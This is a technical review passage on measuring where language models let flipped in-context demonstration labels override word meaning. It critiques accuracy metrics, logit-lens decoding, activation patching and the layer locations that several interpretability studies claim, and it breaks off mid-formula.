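# Measurement pitfalls in locating in-context label override in language models

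## In-context labels, word meaning and the tools for looking inside a model

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In few-shot classification, the simplest case, the prompt contains a few demonstrations, each an input followed by its label, and then a new input without a label. Whatever the model produces next counts as its answer. Since the labels are normally ordinary words, such as "positive" and "negative", the answer can draw on both the meaning those words had in the model's training text and the way the demonstrations use them. These usually agree. Label override occurs when they conflict and the model answers with the label the demonstrations imply instead of the one word meaning favours.

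Several research groups have tried to find where in a model in-context label override happens, and they report particular layers or components within layers. Their answers differ, partly because of how they measured. Understanding these results first requires a clear understanding of the behaviour itself, which is easy to confuse with other things.

### One prompt, three sets of labels

A short prompt about film reviews can set up the conflict. Each line except the last contains "Review:", the text of a review, "Label:" and a label. The last line ends after "Label:", and the model has to supply the next word.

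| Review | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and funny. | positive | negative | bar |
| Two hours of boredom. | negative | positive | foo |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | positive | foo |
| I loved every minute. | positive | negative | bar |
| The cast is superb. | (positive) | (negative) | (bar) |

The words in brackets do not appear in the prompt. They are the answers that the demonstrations imply for the last review, the query.

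With correct labels, it is hard to tell whether a right answer came from word meaning or from the demonstrations, because both lead to "positive". Flipped labels (some papers call them permuted or inverted) separate the two influences. The demonstrations consistently swap the words, so a model that follows them has to call a superb cast "negative". Unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" have no connection with film quality outside the prompt, so a model can get them right reliably only by using the demonstrations. They therefore test whether a model can learn a labelling rule from the prompt at all, but they don't test override, because the labels have no relevant prior meaning to override.

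### What counts as override

A single answer cannot establish override. Suppose a model reads the flipped version and answers "negative" to "The cast is superb." The exchanged labels imply that answer, but a model that simply repeats the most recent label would also give it, because the last demonstration is labeled "negative". If the query is instead "The jokes fall flat.", a model that overrides the usual label meanings would answer "positive", while one that repeats the last label would still answer "negative". Establishing override therefore requires testing many positive and negative reviews and finding that the model answers "negative" to the positive ones and "positive" to the negative ones.

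Copying can produce striking numbers when a study tests only one kind of query. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all carried the label "cat" (homogeneous labels), and then tested them on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was at most 12%, and exactly 0% in four of the six models, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. A model that answers "cat" to everything scores 0% on dogs, 100% on cats and 50% over both classes together, so the dog score alone can't distinguish copying from override. Liu scores only the dog items because averaging over both classes would hide the effect. Liu describes the result as labels overriding semantics, which is true in a loose sense, but the models' answers have stopped depending on the description, and the two labels have not exchanged meanings.

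Recency matters as much as frequency. When Liu put one correctly labelled "dog" demonstration eighth, right before the query, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. Putting the same demonstration first had no effect. A rule inferred from eight examples should not depend so heavily on the position of the one exception.

A model can also adopt the labels in its prompt without adopting a rule for assigning them. Liu tested this with five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb), shuffled among the demonstrations so that they bore no relation to the inputs. Four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". In the film prompt, such a model would answer "foo" or "bar" instead of "positive", but pick between them without regard to the review. Liu also describes the demonstrated labels as an exhaustive answer vocabulary, which seems too strong for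 ordinary words. In a version with four animals, where no demonstration had the label "dog", Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still chose "dog" for 44% and 46% of the dog descriptions.

That leaves plain error. Contradictory evidence may just degrade the answers until they have no relation to the review. The way to tell this apart from override is accuracy, scored against the true labels, on a task with two labels and equally many test items of each. Suppose, for simplicity, that word meaning always gives the true label. Let *m* be the share of items that the model answers by word meaning, and *d* the share that it answers by the flipped demonstrations, with guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

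accuracy = *m* + (1 − *m* − *d*)/2 = 1/2 + (*m* − *d*)/2.

Accuracy of 50% means only that *m* equals *d*. A model scores 50% if it guesses every time, repeats a single label throughout, or follows the demonstrations on half the items and word meaning on the other half. Because of this last case, 50% accuracy does not rule out override on individual items. Accuracy well below 50% requires *d* to exceed *m*, so the model must be systematically wrong, which requires information about the right answer.

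The equal split of test items matters here. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models on eight tasks. On a paraphrase task, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 67.6% with no demonstrations, 33.5% after one flipped demonstration and 33.6% after one correct demonstration. Because the correct demonstration lowered the score just as much, the drop is not evidence of override. The scores with and without a demonstration add up to about 100%, as one would expect if the model had switched from one constant answer to the other on a lopsided test set. A low score should therefore be compared with the same model's score under correct labels.

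### Which models do it

Behavioural work usually starts from *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023). The paper tests models on six classification tasks, including film-review sentiment, duplicate questions and hate speech, with 16 demonstrations per class. It flips a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all, but leaves the test labels unchanged. On a two-label task, flipping half the labels makes them random. A model that starts at 80% accuracy would end at 20% if it inverted every answer, and at 80% if the flipped labels had no effect on its answers.

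With every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Inverting all its original answers would have given 9.7%, so it followed the flipped labels on most items but not all. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Each of the six tasks had 100 test items, and if all 600 items are treated as independent, guessing would score within about four points of 50% nineteen times out of twenty. Both results are well below that range. The GPT-3 models, up to the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after further training on tasks phrased as instructions, did not drop significantly below chance at any size.

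Wei and colleagues conclude that override emerges with scale. The comparison is fair within the PaLM family, where the models differ only in size, but less reliable across families. GPT-3's largest model is nearly three times the size of the middle PaLM model, yet the paper classes all the GPT-3 models as "small" because they behave like small models, which assumes part of its conclusion. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its other models. Flan-PaLM also shows that training can remove the effect without a change in model size.

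The foo/bar version helps to explain what the weaker models lack. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when unrelated words replaced the natural labels, so some of them could hardly learn a labelling rule at all. Instruction tuning helped with foo/bar (Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points) but hurt override. Nearly all models did better with foo/bar than with flipped labels. Learning the rule and setting aside the ordinary meaning of the words are evidently separate abilities, and a model can have one without the other.

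Later work found override in smaller models. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations from zero up to the limit of the context window. They scored answers against the *flipped* labels, so accuracy above 50% in their figures indicates override. They found accuracy well above that level, and they dispute the earlier claim that small models leave their predictions unchanged. The models remained less confident under flipped labels than under correct ones, spreading probability more evenly over the answers, and this gap levelled off instead of closing as demonstrations accumulated. These results suggest that the labels' original meaning still affects a model after its answers have switched.

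They also varied the order of the demonstrations. With equal numbers of correct and flipped demonstrations, predictions leaned towards whichever kind was nearer the query. This differs from the copying described above because the model carries over the relation between reviews and labels, not a single label word. Position therefore affects genuine override as well.

Krishna Kumar reaches the opposite verdict, that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels, on the strength of a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. On a two-label task those are always different words, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero for any model whatever. The accuracy figures in the same paper are far more informative. These are for SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences:

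| Model | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The base Llama model was well below 50% after eight demonstrations. It also reached 41.1% on IMDB, a set of longer reviews. The instruction-tuned version stopped near chance on SST-2, much as Flan-PaLM did. Scores in most rows were still falling steeply at eight demonstrations, so there is little reason to treat eight as a limit. The paper incorrectly cites Wei and colleagues as having shown that GPT-3 can flip labels.

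Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, went up to 128 demonstrations. One of their tasks used financial news sentences with three sentiment labels, which they rotated so that each word took over another's meaning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did learn the rotated labels, but needed many more demonstrations than it did for the paper's other tasks, in which it had to adopt a persona. They model the process as an accumulation of evidence. If *N* is the number of demonstrations and *p* the probability of the answer they imply, then

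log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + γ*N*^(1 − α).

Here *b* is the starting point, which is negative when word meaning favours another answer; γ is the weight of the evidence; and α, fitted to the data, makes later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. The curve of *p* is flat at first, then steep, then flat again, and it crosses one half at *N* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1 − α)). The full model also covers direct interventions on the language model's activations, and its predictions in the flipped-label task correlated at 0.96 with held-out results. If something like this is right, whether a language model "cannot override" word meaning usually depends on the number of demonstrations. With eight, it might still be on the first flat part of the curve, even if 32 or 100 would take it past the crossing.

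The evidence is weaker for models of around a billion parameters. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven of them with consistently flipped labels, scored against the flipped answers, and report that all of them learned the new associations. They measured the gain in accuracy over a prompt with no demonstrations. But a model that classifies reviews with 70% accuracy by word meaning starts at 30% when scored against flipped labels, so it would gain 20 points just by guessing at random. An average gain shows that the demonstrations had some effect, but not whether any of these models passed 50%, which is what we would need to know.

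This matters because much of the work that looks for label override inside models uses models of about this size. Liu's internal measurements, for instance, come from Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B under homogeneous labels. The mechanism they locate may well be real, but it is a mechanism for copying a repeated label, and connecting it with the exchange of meanings in text-davinci-002 would require a further argument.

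### From the prompt to a logit

The models in question are nearly all transformers, and only a few of their parts matter for what follows. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 16 of them in both Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. In symbols, if *h*ₗ is the residual stream at some position after layer *l*,

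*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ,

where *a*ₗ is the output of the layer's attention heads and *m*ₗ that of its MLP.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Pythia-1B has eight heads per layer and 128 in total. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately.

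In the film prompt, the model predicts the label from the vector at the final position, the last token of the prompt. That vector starts out representing only that token, which is effectively a punctuation mark. Attention heads have to bring in any information from the rest of the prompt, including the superb cast and the four earlier labels. Some of this information may come directly from the label positions, where "positive" and "negative" appear after the demonstrations, and some may pass through other positions first. An explanation of override has to show how "negative" gets from the label positions to the final position and how it comes to outweigh what the review suggests.

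After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, its logit: if *w*ₜ is the row for token *t* and *h* the normalized vector, the logit is *z*ₜ = *w*ₜ · *h*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities,

*p*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ),

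where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Divide the probability of "negative" by that of "positive" and the sum cancels, which leaves exp(*z*_negative − *z*_positive). A lead of one logit thus makes "negative" about 2.7 times as likely as "positive", however much probability goes to other words.

The final vector is a sum of what all the layers added, so researchers can try to find which layers put "negative" ahead. They have three main tools. They can decode an intermediate layer by applying the model's own final normalization and output matrix to the unfinished residual stream to see which label would score highest. They can patch, which means copying an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measuring the change in output. Or they can ablate a component by setting its output to zero or to an average, then check whether the behaviour persists.

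Each of these yields a layer number, and the numbers can differ. When Liu decoded the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the prompts with homogeneous and with balanced labels diverged at layer 3, but both still gave the right answer almost every time at layers 9 to 11, and the repeated label took over completely only by layer 14. Patching the same model ranked layers 14, 9, 15, 7 and 10 highest, and no single layer closed more than 6.7% of the gap between the two prompts. In Pythia-1B, patching singled out layer 7. The two heads whose output most directly favoured the repeated label are in layers 10 and 11, but setting them to zero did not weaken the effect, although it did damage the answers under balanced labels.

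Some of this may reflect a process that spreads over many layers. But decoding an intermediate vector with the output matrix assumes that the vector is already in a form suited to that matrix. The result of a patch depends on both prompts, and when a head is ablated, other heads may compensate for it. A layer number can therefore reflect the tool as well as the model, and it isn't possible to tell from the number alone how much is due to each.

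## What "where the override happens" can mean, and the locations claimed

Some of the differences between reported layer numbers would remain even if every tool worked perfectly, because researchers use "where the override happens" in at least four senses and often switch between them within a paper.

### Four senses of location

Suppose a model answers a query correctly when the demonstrations have correct labels and wrongly when they have misleading ones. Suppose also that a researcher can decode the residual stream at the final position after every layer *l*. The margin is the logit of the true label minus that of the misleading one. Let *c*ₗ be the margin under correct labels and *f*ₗ the margin under misleading labels. After the last layer, *c* is positive and *f* is negative.

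The *divergence layer* is the first layer where *c*ₗ − *f*ₗ exceeds some threshold. The choice of threshold matters a lot, as the example below shows.

The *crossover layer* is the first layer from which *f*ₗ stays negative, meaning that the misleading label stays ahead of the true one.

*Restoring components* are heads, MLPs or whole layers that bring the true answer back when a researcher copies their activity from the correct-label run into the misleading run. The usual score is recovery, the share of the final gap between the two runs that this patch closes.

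Location can also mean a token position. If copying the residual stream from the other run into only the label positions at a given layer changes the answer, those positions hold the relevant information at that layer. The same test works for the final position. The result depends on the layer tested because attention moves information between positions.

An invented five-layer model shows how much these can differ. Its input is the film prompt from the previous section, with "The cast is superb." as the query. The last demonstration is a positive review, so the most recent label is "positive" under correct labels and "negative" under flipped ones.

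| Layer | What it does | Margin so far, correct labels | Margin so far, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the ordinary meaning of the query review | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | Copies the most recent label | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 | Writes at each label position whether the review before it was positive or negative | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | Fetches the label that followed positive reviews, in a form the output matrix cannot yet read | +2.5 | +1.5 |
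| 5 | Turns the fetched label into logits | +5.5 | −1.5 |

The margins diverge at layer 2 because a head there copies the latest label regardless of the reviews' content, but the misleading label doesn't overtake the true one until layer 5. Patching attention outputs at the final position closes six sevenths of the gap at layer 4, but only one seventh at layer 2, which leaves the answer wrong. The lookup depends on the pairing of reviews with labels, which is complete at the label positions after layer 3, before any information about it has reached the final position.

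Even the divergence layer is ambiguous here. With enough prompts, a significance test would detect the one-logit difference at layer 2. A threshold of half the final gap, 3.5 logits out of 7, would put the divergence at layer 5. Published studies use both kinds of criteria.

### Divergence across eleven models

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the half-gap rule. They tested eleven models on fourteen classification datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and news topics. Eight of the models were pretrained only, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, and three were instruction-tuned versions of these. Their flipped prompts rotated the labels, so all inputs in a class carried the same wrong label. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 sequences of up to 40 demonstrations (20 for GPT2-XL, which has a shorter context). They then measured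 calibrated accuracy. With two labels, this is how often the true label's probability exceeds that label's median probability over the dataset.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 28 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels. On the nine datasets with more than two labels, it also ended up choosing the label implied by the rotation twice as often as at the start, so the drop with flipped labels came partly from following them and not just from confusion.

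They then decoded every layer with the logit lens. Accuracy under the two kinds of label was similar in the early layers and then separated at what they call the critical layer. In GPT-J, this fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, which is striking given how different the tasks were. The critical layer varied more across models, from about a quarter to about half of the way up. GPT-J separated halfway through its 28 layers, Pythia-6.9B at layer 9 of 32, Llama-2-7B at layers 13 to 17 of 32, and the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B at layers 10 to 13 of 44.

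A critical layer is a divergence layer. It does not mark where the misleading label overtakes the correct one, because accuracy under flipped labels keeps falling for many layers afterwards. Accuracy is also averaged over datasets with different numbers of labels, so no single value marks the crossover.

One of their tests helps interpret the layers before the split. On SST-2, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Under incorrect demonstrations, intermediate layers could beat chance with the ordinary words but not with the letters. The early accuracy therefore seems to come from the meaning of the label words, and the demonstrations' labelling rule seems to take effect later.

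Halawi and colleagues also make a claim about components. They looked for "false induction heads", which attend to earlier labels, favour labels that followed inputs of the query's own class, and raise the probability of the labels they attend to. With *K* possible labels, they scored the first two properties as

prefix-matching score = (attention to labels after same-class inputs) − (attention to labels after other inputs)/(*K* − 1).

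Scores stay low in early layers and rise around the critical layers. The researchers chose the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J using a toy task of sorting words into vegetables, sports and animals. Removing those heads also narrowed the accuracy gap on the real datasets. This is causal evidence, but removing a head's activity is a different test from restoring an answer with activity from another run, and a head can pass one and fail the other.

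The score does not depend on whether a label is true, so "false" describes the prompt more than the head. A head that finds earlier reviews of the same kind and copies their labels would promote the right answer when the labels are correct and the wrong one when they are flipped.

### Crossover and restoration in a 16-layer model

Liu gives the clearest account of a crossover, called "encode-then-override", in which intermediate layers contain the correct answer and later layers replace it. The Llama-3.2-1B measurements from the previous section are a useful hard case, although they involve a repeated word taking over rather than an exchanged meaning. Divergence appears at layer 3, collapse occurs between layers 11 and 14, and patching gives the best results at layers 14, 9, 15, 7 and 10.

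The divergence at layer 3 is certainly not due to chance (Liu reports *p* = 4.7 × 10⁻²⁴ after correcting for the number of tests), but the *p*-value does not show that the difference is large or connected to the final error. By layers 9 to 11, both kinds of prompt decode to the right answer nearly every time, so the layer 3 difference no longer shows in accuracy. The runs diverge again after that. Layer 3 may contain some precondition for the later failure, but it is not where the final answers diverge.

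Accuracy falls from near 100% to zero between layers 11 and 14. Liu scores an item as correct when "dog" has a higher probability than "cat", so this fall means that the repeated label becomes more probable than the true one on practically every item.

Liu takes the patching results as causal confirmation of this range because layer 14 ranks first. The rest of the ranking fits less well, since the top five layers omit 12 and 13, which are also part of the collapse, and include 7, 9 and 10, which come before it. Layer 14 is also a weak candidate for the location, because patching it alone closes only 6.7% of the gap. Patching the best three layers together closes 41.9%, and patching the best five closes 89.2%. If single-layer effects simply added up, five layers at no more than 6.7% each could close at most 33.5%. Most of the recovery therefore comes from patching several layers at once, although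 the probability scale may exaggerate this, because a small push barely changes a probability near zero.

The earlier layers in the list may be there because, like layer 4 of the invented model, they bring label information to the final position before the output matrix can read it. Liu patched attention outputs only at the final position, so the experiment cannot show whether that information was already available at the label positions.

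In Pythia-1B, the other model that Liu examined internally, the override happens gradually across layers 7 to 11, and layer 7 matters most for patching. Liu calls the two circuits qualitatively identical, though Llama's is more spread out. They may follow the same order of events, but a layer number taken from one model would be off by almost half the stack in the other.

Liu also concludes from the sequence that no Bayesian account of in-context learning can explain a model that computes the right answer and then discards it. The invented model suggests that a Bayesian account could explain the same sequence. In Bayesian updating, the log-odds after seeing the evidence are the log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. If a network adds word meaning in layer 1 and the evidence from the labels in layer 5, the true answer will be ahead in between because the label evidence has not yet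 been added. An intermediate readout that favours "dog" may therefore be a partial total rather than a conclusion that the model later abandons.

### A memory at the label positions

Both studies decode only the final position. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) starts from the label positions instead. Its main models are Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. The prompts contain up to twelve short sentences in two classes, mostly with unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar".

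Gao and Gao's account uses two terms from attention. A head compares something computed at the current position with a *key* computed at each earlier position, then copies a *value* from the positions that match. In their account, the residual stream at each label position ends up containing both the label itself, which is the value, and the class of the preceding sentence, which is the key. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the computation runs roughly as follows.

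1. About twenty "writer" heads in layers 10 to 23 carry the class of each sentence to the label that follows it.
2. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, help to write the class of the new sentence at the final position (patching them has 40% of the effect of switching to a sentence of the other class). About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers match this against the stored keys and copy the corresponding labels.
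3. "Copier" heads in layers 30 to 35, together with late MLPs, turn much of what the readers collected into logits.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads in layers 22 to 34 push against the most recent label, which the readers otherwise favour.

Label repetition also gates the readers. If no label has appeared twice, the readers attend to the first token of the prompt and retrieve little. A repeated label produces a signal at the final position that draws their attention away from that token.

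The evidence for the memory comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one place. Swapping the two labels changes the answer through the values at the label positions, while replacing a sentence with one from the other class changes it through the keys. This directly supports the positional sense of location. It also gives the order in which the restoring components act, because the relevant pairing is at the label positions in the middle layers and reaches the final position in later layers.

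The paper also contains a real counterpart to layers 4 and 5 of the invented model. Because the final residual stream is a sum, Gao and Gao could divide Qwen's margin among the layers that wrote it. On prompts with twelve demonstrations, the margin averaged 0.68 nats (for single-token labels, one nat is one logit). Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 nats, while attention in layers 21 to 29, where the main readers are, contributed only 0.14. The answer therefore comes from the last six layers if we go by which layers write it, but from the layers before them if we go by where the information enters the final position. In Llama-3.2-3B, the readers' output reaches the logits without this relay through the late layers. Its readers occupy layers 14 to 27 of 28, a much wider span than in Qwen.

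Gao and Gao's readers closely resemble the false induction heads. Both attend to labels that followed inputs of the query's class and promote those labels. Halawi and colleagues suggested that the split comes late because the model determines whether each demonstration is correct only after the critical layers. In Gao and Gao's account, by contrast, no component has to represent correctness. The model stores which label followed which class, and it stores flipped labels the same way as correct ones.

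This account could also explain the failure with homogeneous labels. If every label position holds "cat", a component that reads those positions retrieves "cat" from any of them, and the repetition opens the gate. The failure would then not require a late component devoted to overriding meaning. But neither study runs the other's prompts, so the connection is still a guess.

### Flipped words and model size

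Most of Gao and Gao's paper concerns unrelated labels, which cannot test override. Its later experiments use words. They wrote the same prompts with natural labels (such as "animal" and "food") and with those labels flipped, and always took the margin in favour of the label that the demonstrations imply. A positive margin under flipped labels therefore means override. They split the two margins into

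*R* = (natural + flipped)/2 and *P* = (natural − flipped)/2,

where *R* is the part that follows the demonstrations and *P* the part that follows word meaning. The natural margin is then *R* + *P* and the flipped margin *R* − *P*. In the three main models *R* was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and *P* about 2.2 to 2.7, so under flipped labels they nearly cancelled.

The split assumes that the demonstrations contribute equally in both versions. Suppose they contribute *a* when they agree with word meaning and *b* when they conflict with it, while meaning contributes *p*. Then *P* equals *p* + (*a* − *b*)/2. A lookup that works less well under conflict would therefore raise *P*, and the two margins alone cannot distinguish this from a stronger influence of word meaning.

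Gao and Gao repeated the measurement on four sizes of Qwen3. They call a head a brake on word meaning if removing it raises *P*, and the last row of the table adds up the effects of all such heads on *P*.

| Qwen3 base model, in nats | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, flipped labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| *R* (demonstrations) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
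| *P* (word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Brakes on word meaning, summed | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

At 0.6 billion parameters the two influences are equal, and at 1.7 billion the flipped margin is still indistinguishable from zero. At 8 billion the margin is 1.05 nats, or odds of nearly three to one for the label the demonstrations imply. Wei and colleagues saw the same trend across much larger models, but here it appears within one family and with only twelve demonstrations. Readers, brakes and a working gate are present at every size, so Gao and Gao conclude that scale changes the balance between existing parts and does not add a new one, and this part of their argument holds up well.

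Their emphasis on the brakes is less convincing. They single out the summed brakes as rising in step with the flipped margin at every size, but the summed effect of the readers also rises at every size, from 2.08 to 5.94 nats. They also tested 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the larger ones, so the sums have more terms at the sizes where they jump. More importantly, the brakes do not grow relative to what they hold back. Divided by *P*, their total is 1.6, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.4 from the smallest model to the largest. If the brakes suppressed a growing share of word meaning, that ratio should rise. The simpler reading of the table is that both influences grow and the demonstrations' influence grows faster.

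In Qwen3-4B, the one model checked, instruction tuning made little difference to the balance between *R* and *P*. Both more than doubled, to 7.30 and 6.75, but the flipped margin was still only about half a nat.

Word labels also changed which heads mattered. For unrelated labels, Gao and Gao named a set of 79 heads in Qwen3-4B. They had to add 110 more to account for natural labels, for a total of 189 of the model's 1,152 heads. Many of the added readers also attend to the matching labels when the labels are "foo" and "bar", but they have little effect on the answer in that case. A set of heads located with unrelated labels therefore shows only part of where a model processes flipped words. The set also leaves out the source of the word-meaning part, which Gao and Gao place outside the circuit, partly in MLPs.

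### Late MLPs and competing rules

Two further studies do not test label override, although their results could easily be mistaken for competing claims about where it happens. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) distinguishes identifying the kind of answer a task requires from matching each input to its answer. The paper covers eight transformers and Mamba, a model without attention, from 370 million to 13 billion parameters. To test the first process, Kim copied MLP outputs from a prompt that pairs names with foods into one that pairs names with sports, at layers about 75% to 92% of the way up the model. The output shifted towards foods in every trial. To test the second, Kim copied the entire residual stream at the final position, after layer 22 of OPT-1.3B, from a prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into one that pairs him with tennis. The answer changed to basketball 62% of the time.

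The comparison of 100% with 62% doesn't support Kim's conclusion that there is a double dissociation, meaning two separable mechanisms. One patch replaces the output of an MLP, while the other replaces the whole residual stream, which already includes earlier MLP outputs. The success criteria also differ, with one requiring a shift towards a category and the other an exact word. Layer 22 is the second-last layer of OPT-1.3B, where the stream should contain a nearly finished answer, so the effect of copying it is weak evidence of where the model formed the pairing.

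Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. For OPT-1.3B, the difference between same-category and different-category patching is 148% in one result and about 11% in another. Kim also reports success rates of 83.3% for outputs that were already likely under the model and 41.7% for unlikely ones, but later reverses the two figures.

Even taken at face value, the finding about late MLPs concerns a different question. Flipping "positive" and "negative" changes how inputs are paired with labels but leaves the task type unchanged, because both labels are the same kind of answer. Kim's evidence for the pairing is the late, whole-stream patch.

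*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies conflicts between demonstrations, rather than between demonstrations and word meaning. The model has to infer an arithmetic operator from examples in one task and the meanings of invented words in the other. Without demonstrations, all four models tested performed at chance. A single corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. On the operator task, Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the corrupted operator in 81% of the cases where the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one.

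Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to find where each of the two rules appears in the residual stream. The probes detected both rules most clearly in early to middle layers. With the logit lens, confidence in either rule appeared only in late layers. A divergence layer thus depends on the instrument as well as the threshold, since a probe can detect information that the output matrix cannot yet decode. The lens readings also come from altered prompts that ask for the rule itself rather than its result. The paper assigns a group of attention heads to each stage. "Vulnerability heads", in early to middle layers, attend too much to particular positions and react strongly when the demonstration there is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", in late layers, reduce their support for the right answer.

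With one corrupted demonstration, the correct rule still had a probability of 0.393 at the latest decoded layer, against 0.221 for the corrupted rule. These figures show no crossover, even though the corruption makes some individual answers wrong. A location read from such curves describes a typical prompt, which may not be one that failed.

### Where the claims conflict

The studies differ in the kind of conflict, the models and the sense of location all at once.

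| Study | Conflict in the prompts | Models examined internally | Location claimed | Sense it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Flipped labels | Eleven, 410M to 20B | Critical layers a quarter to half of the way up, later heads | Divergence, with removal for the heads |
| Liu | Homogeneous labels | Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B | Layers 7 to 11 and 12 to 15, of 16 | Crossover, restoring components |
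| Gao and Gao | Unrelated labels, then flipped words | Three of 3B to 4B, plus Qwen3 from 0.6B to 8B | Label positions in middle layers, then upper-layer readers | Token position, restoring components |
| Kim | Different tasks or pairings | Nine, 370M to 13B | Late MLPs, late residual stream | Restoring components |
| Jiao and colleagues | One corrupted demonstration | Four, 0.6B to 8B | Rules in early to middle layers, confidence in late ones | Divergence, by probe and by lens |

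Some of the conflicts arise only because the studies measured different things. In Llama-2-7B, Halawi and colleagues measured where two accuracy curves separate under flipped labels and found critical layers at 13 to 17. In the same model, Kim measured which components can change the kind of answer and found task information in the MLPs of layers 24 to 29. Both could be right, and Kim's result could also be compatible with Gao and Gao's finding that late MLPs in Qwen3-4B, on balance, work against a change in the retrieved label.

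The papers disagree more seriously about how concentrated the mechanism is. Halawi and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the effect in GPT-J to five heads, and Liu finds that four are enough to restore most of the answer in Pythia-1B. Gao and Gao argue that no small set of heads could produce the override in Qwen3-4B, because no head there contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer. That figure is not comparable with the one for GPT-J, where the five heads favour the flipped label over the true one by 6.5 logits on average. Halawi and colleagues normalized each head's output by itself before decoding it, which can enlarge a small vector considerably, while Gao and Gao scaled each contribution by the size of the full residual stream. The two figures therefore don't show how much the models themselves differ.

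Only Halawi and colleagues and Gao and Gao examined the internals of models given consistently flipped labels, and they studied different models. Gao and Gao traced information from the label positions in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, where demonstrations and word meaning have nearly equal influence. In Qwen3-8B, where the flipped labels clearly outweigh word meaning, Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time and tested the gate, but did not repeat the tracing.

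## Reading a model's answer from its intermediate layers

Liu's crossover in Llama-3.2-1B and the critical layers that Halawi and colleagues reported in eleven models were both found with the logit lens, which decodes the residual stream at intermediate layers. The lens needs no training and works on any transformer with public weights. But it has a systematic error that, on a two-label task, can make a layer seem to hold the right answer even when nothing in the layer separates the two classes of input.

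### The formula and what it leaves out

At the final position, a model with *L* layers gives token *t* the logit *w*ₜ · Norm(*h*_L), where Norm stands for the final normalization. The logit lens puts an earlier state into the same expression:

logit of *t* at layer *l* = *w*ₜ · Norm(*h*ₗ).

The final state is *h*ₗ plus everything the later layers add. Using *h*ₗ alone therefore sets those additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The result is the prediction of a truncated model that was never trained to make predictions.

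With two labels only the margin matters. For "dog" against "cat" it is

*d*ₗ = (*w*_dog − *w*_cat) · Norm(*h*ₗ),

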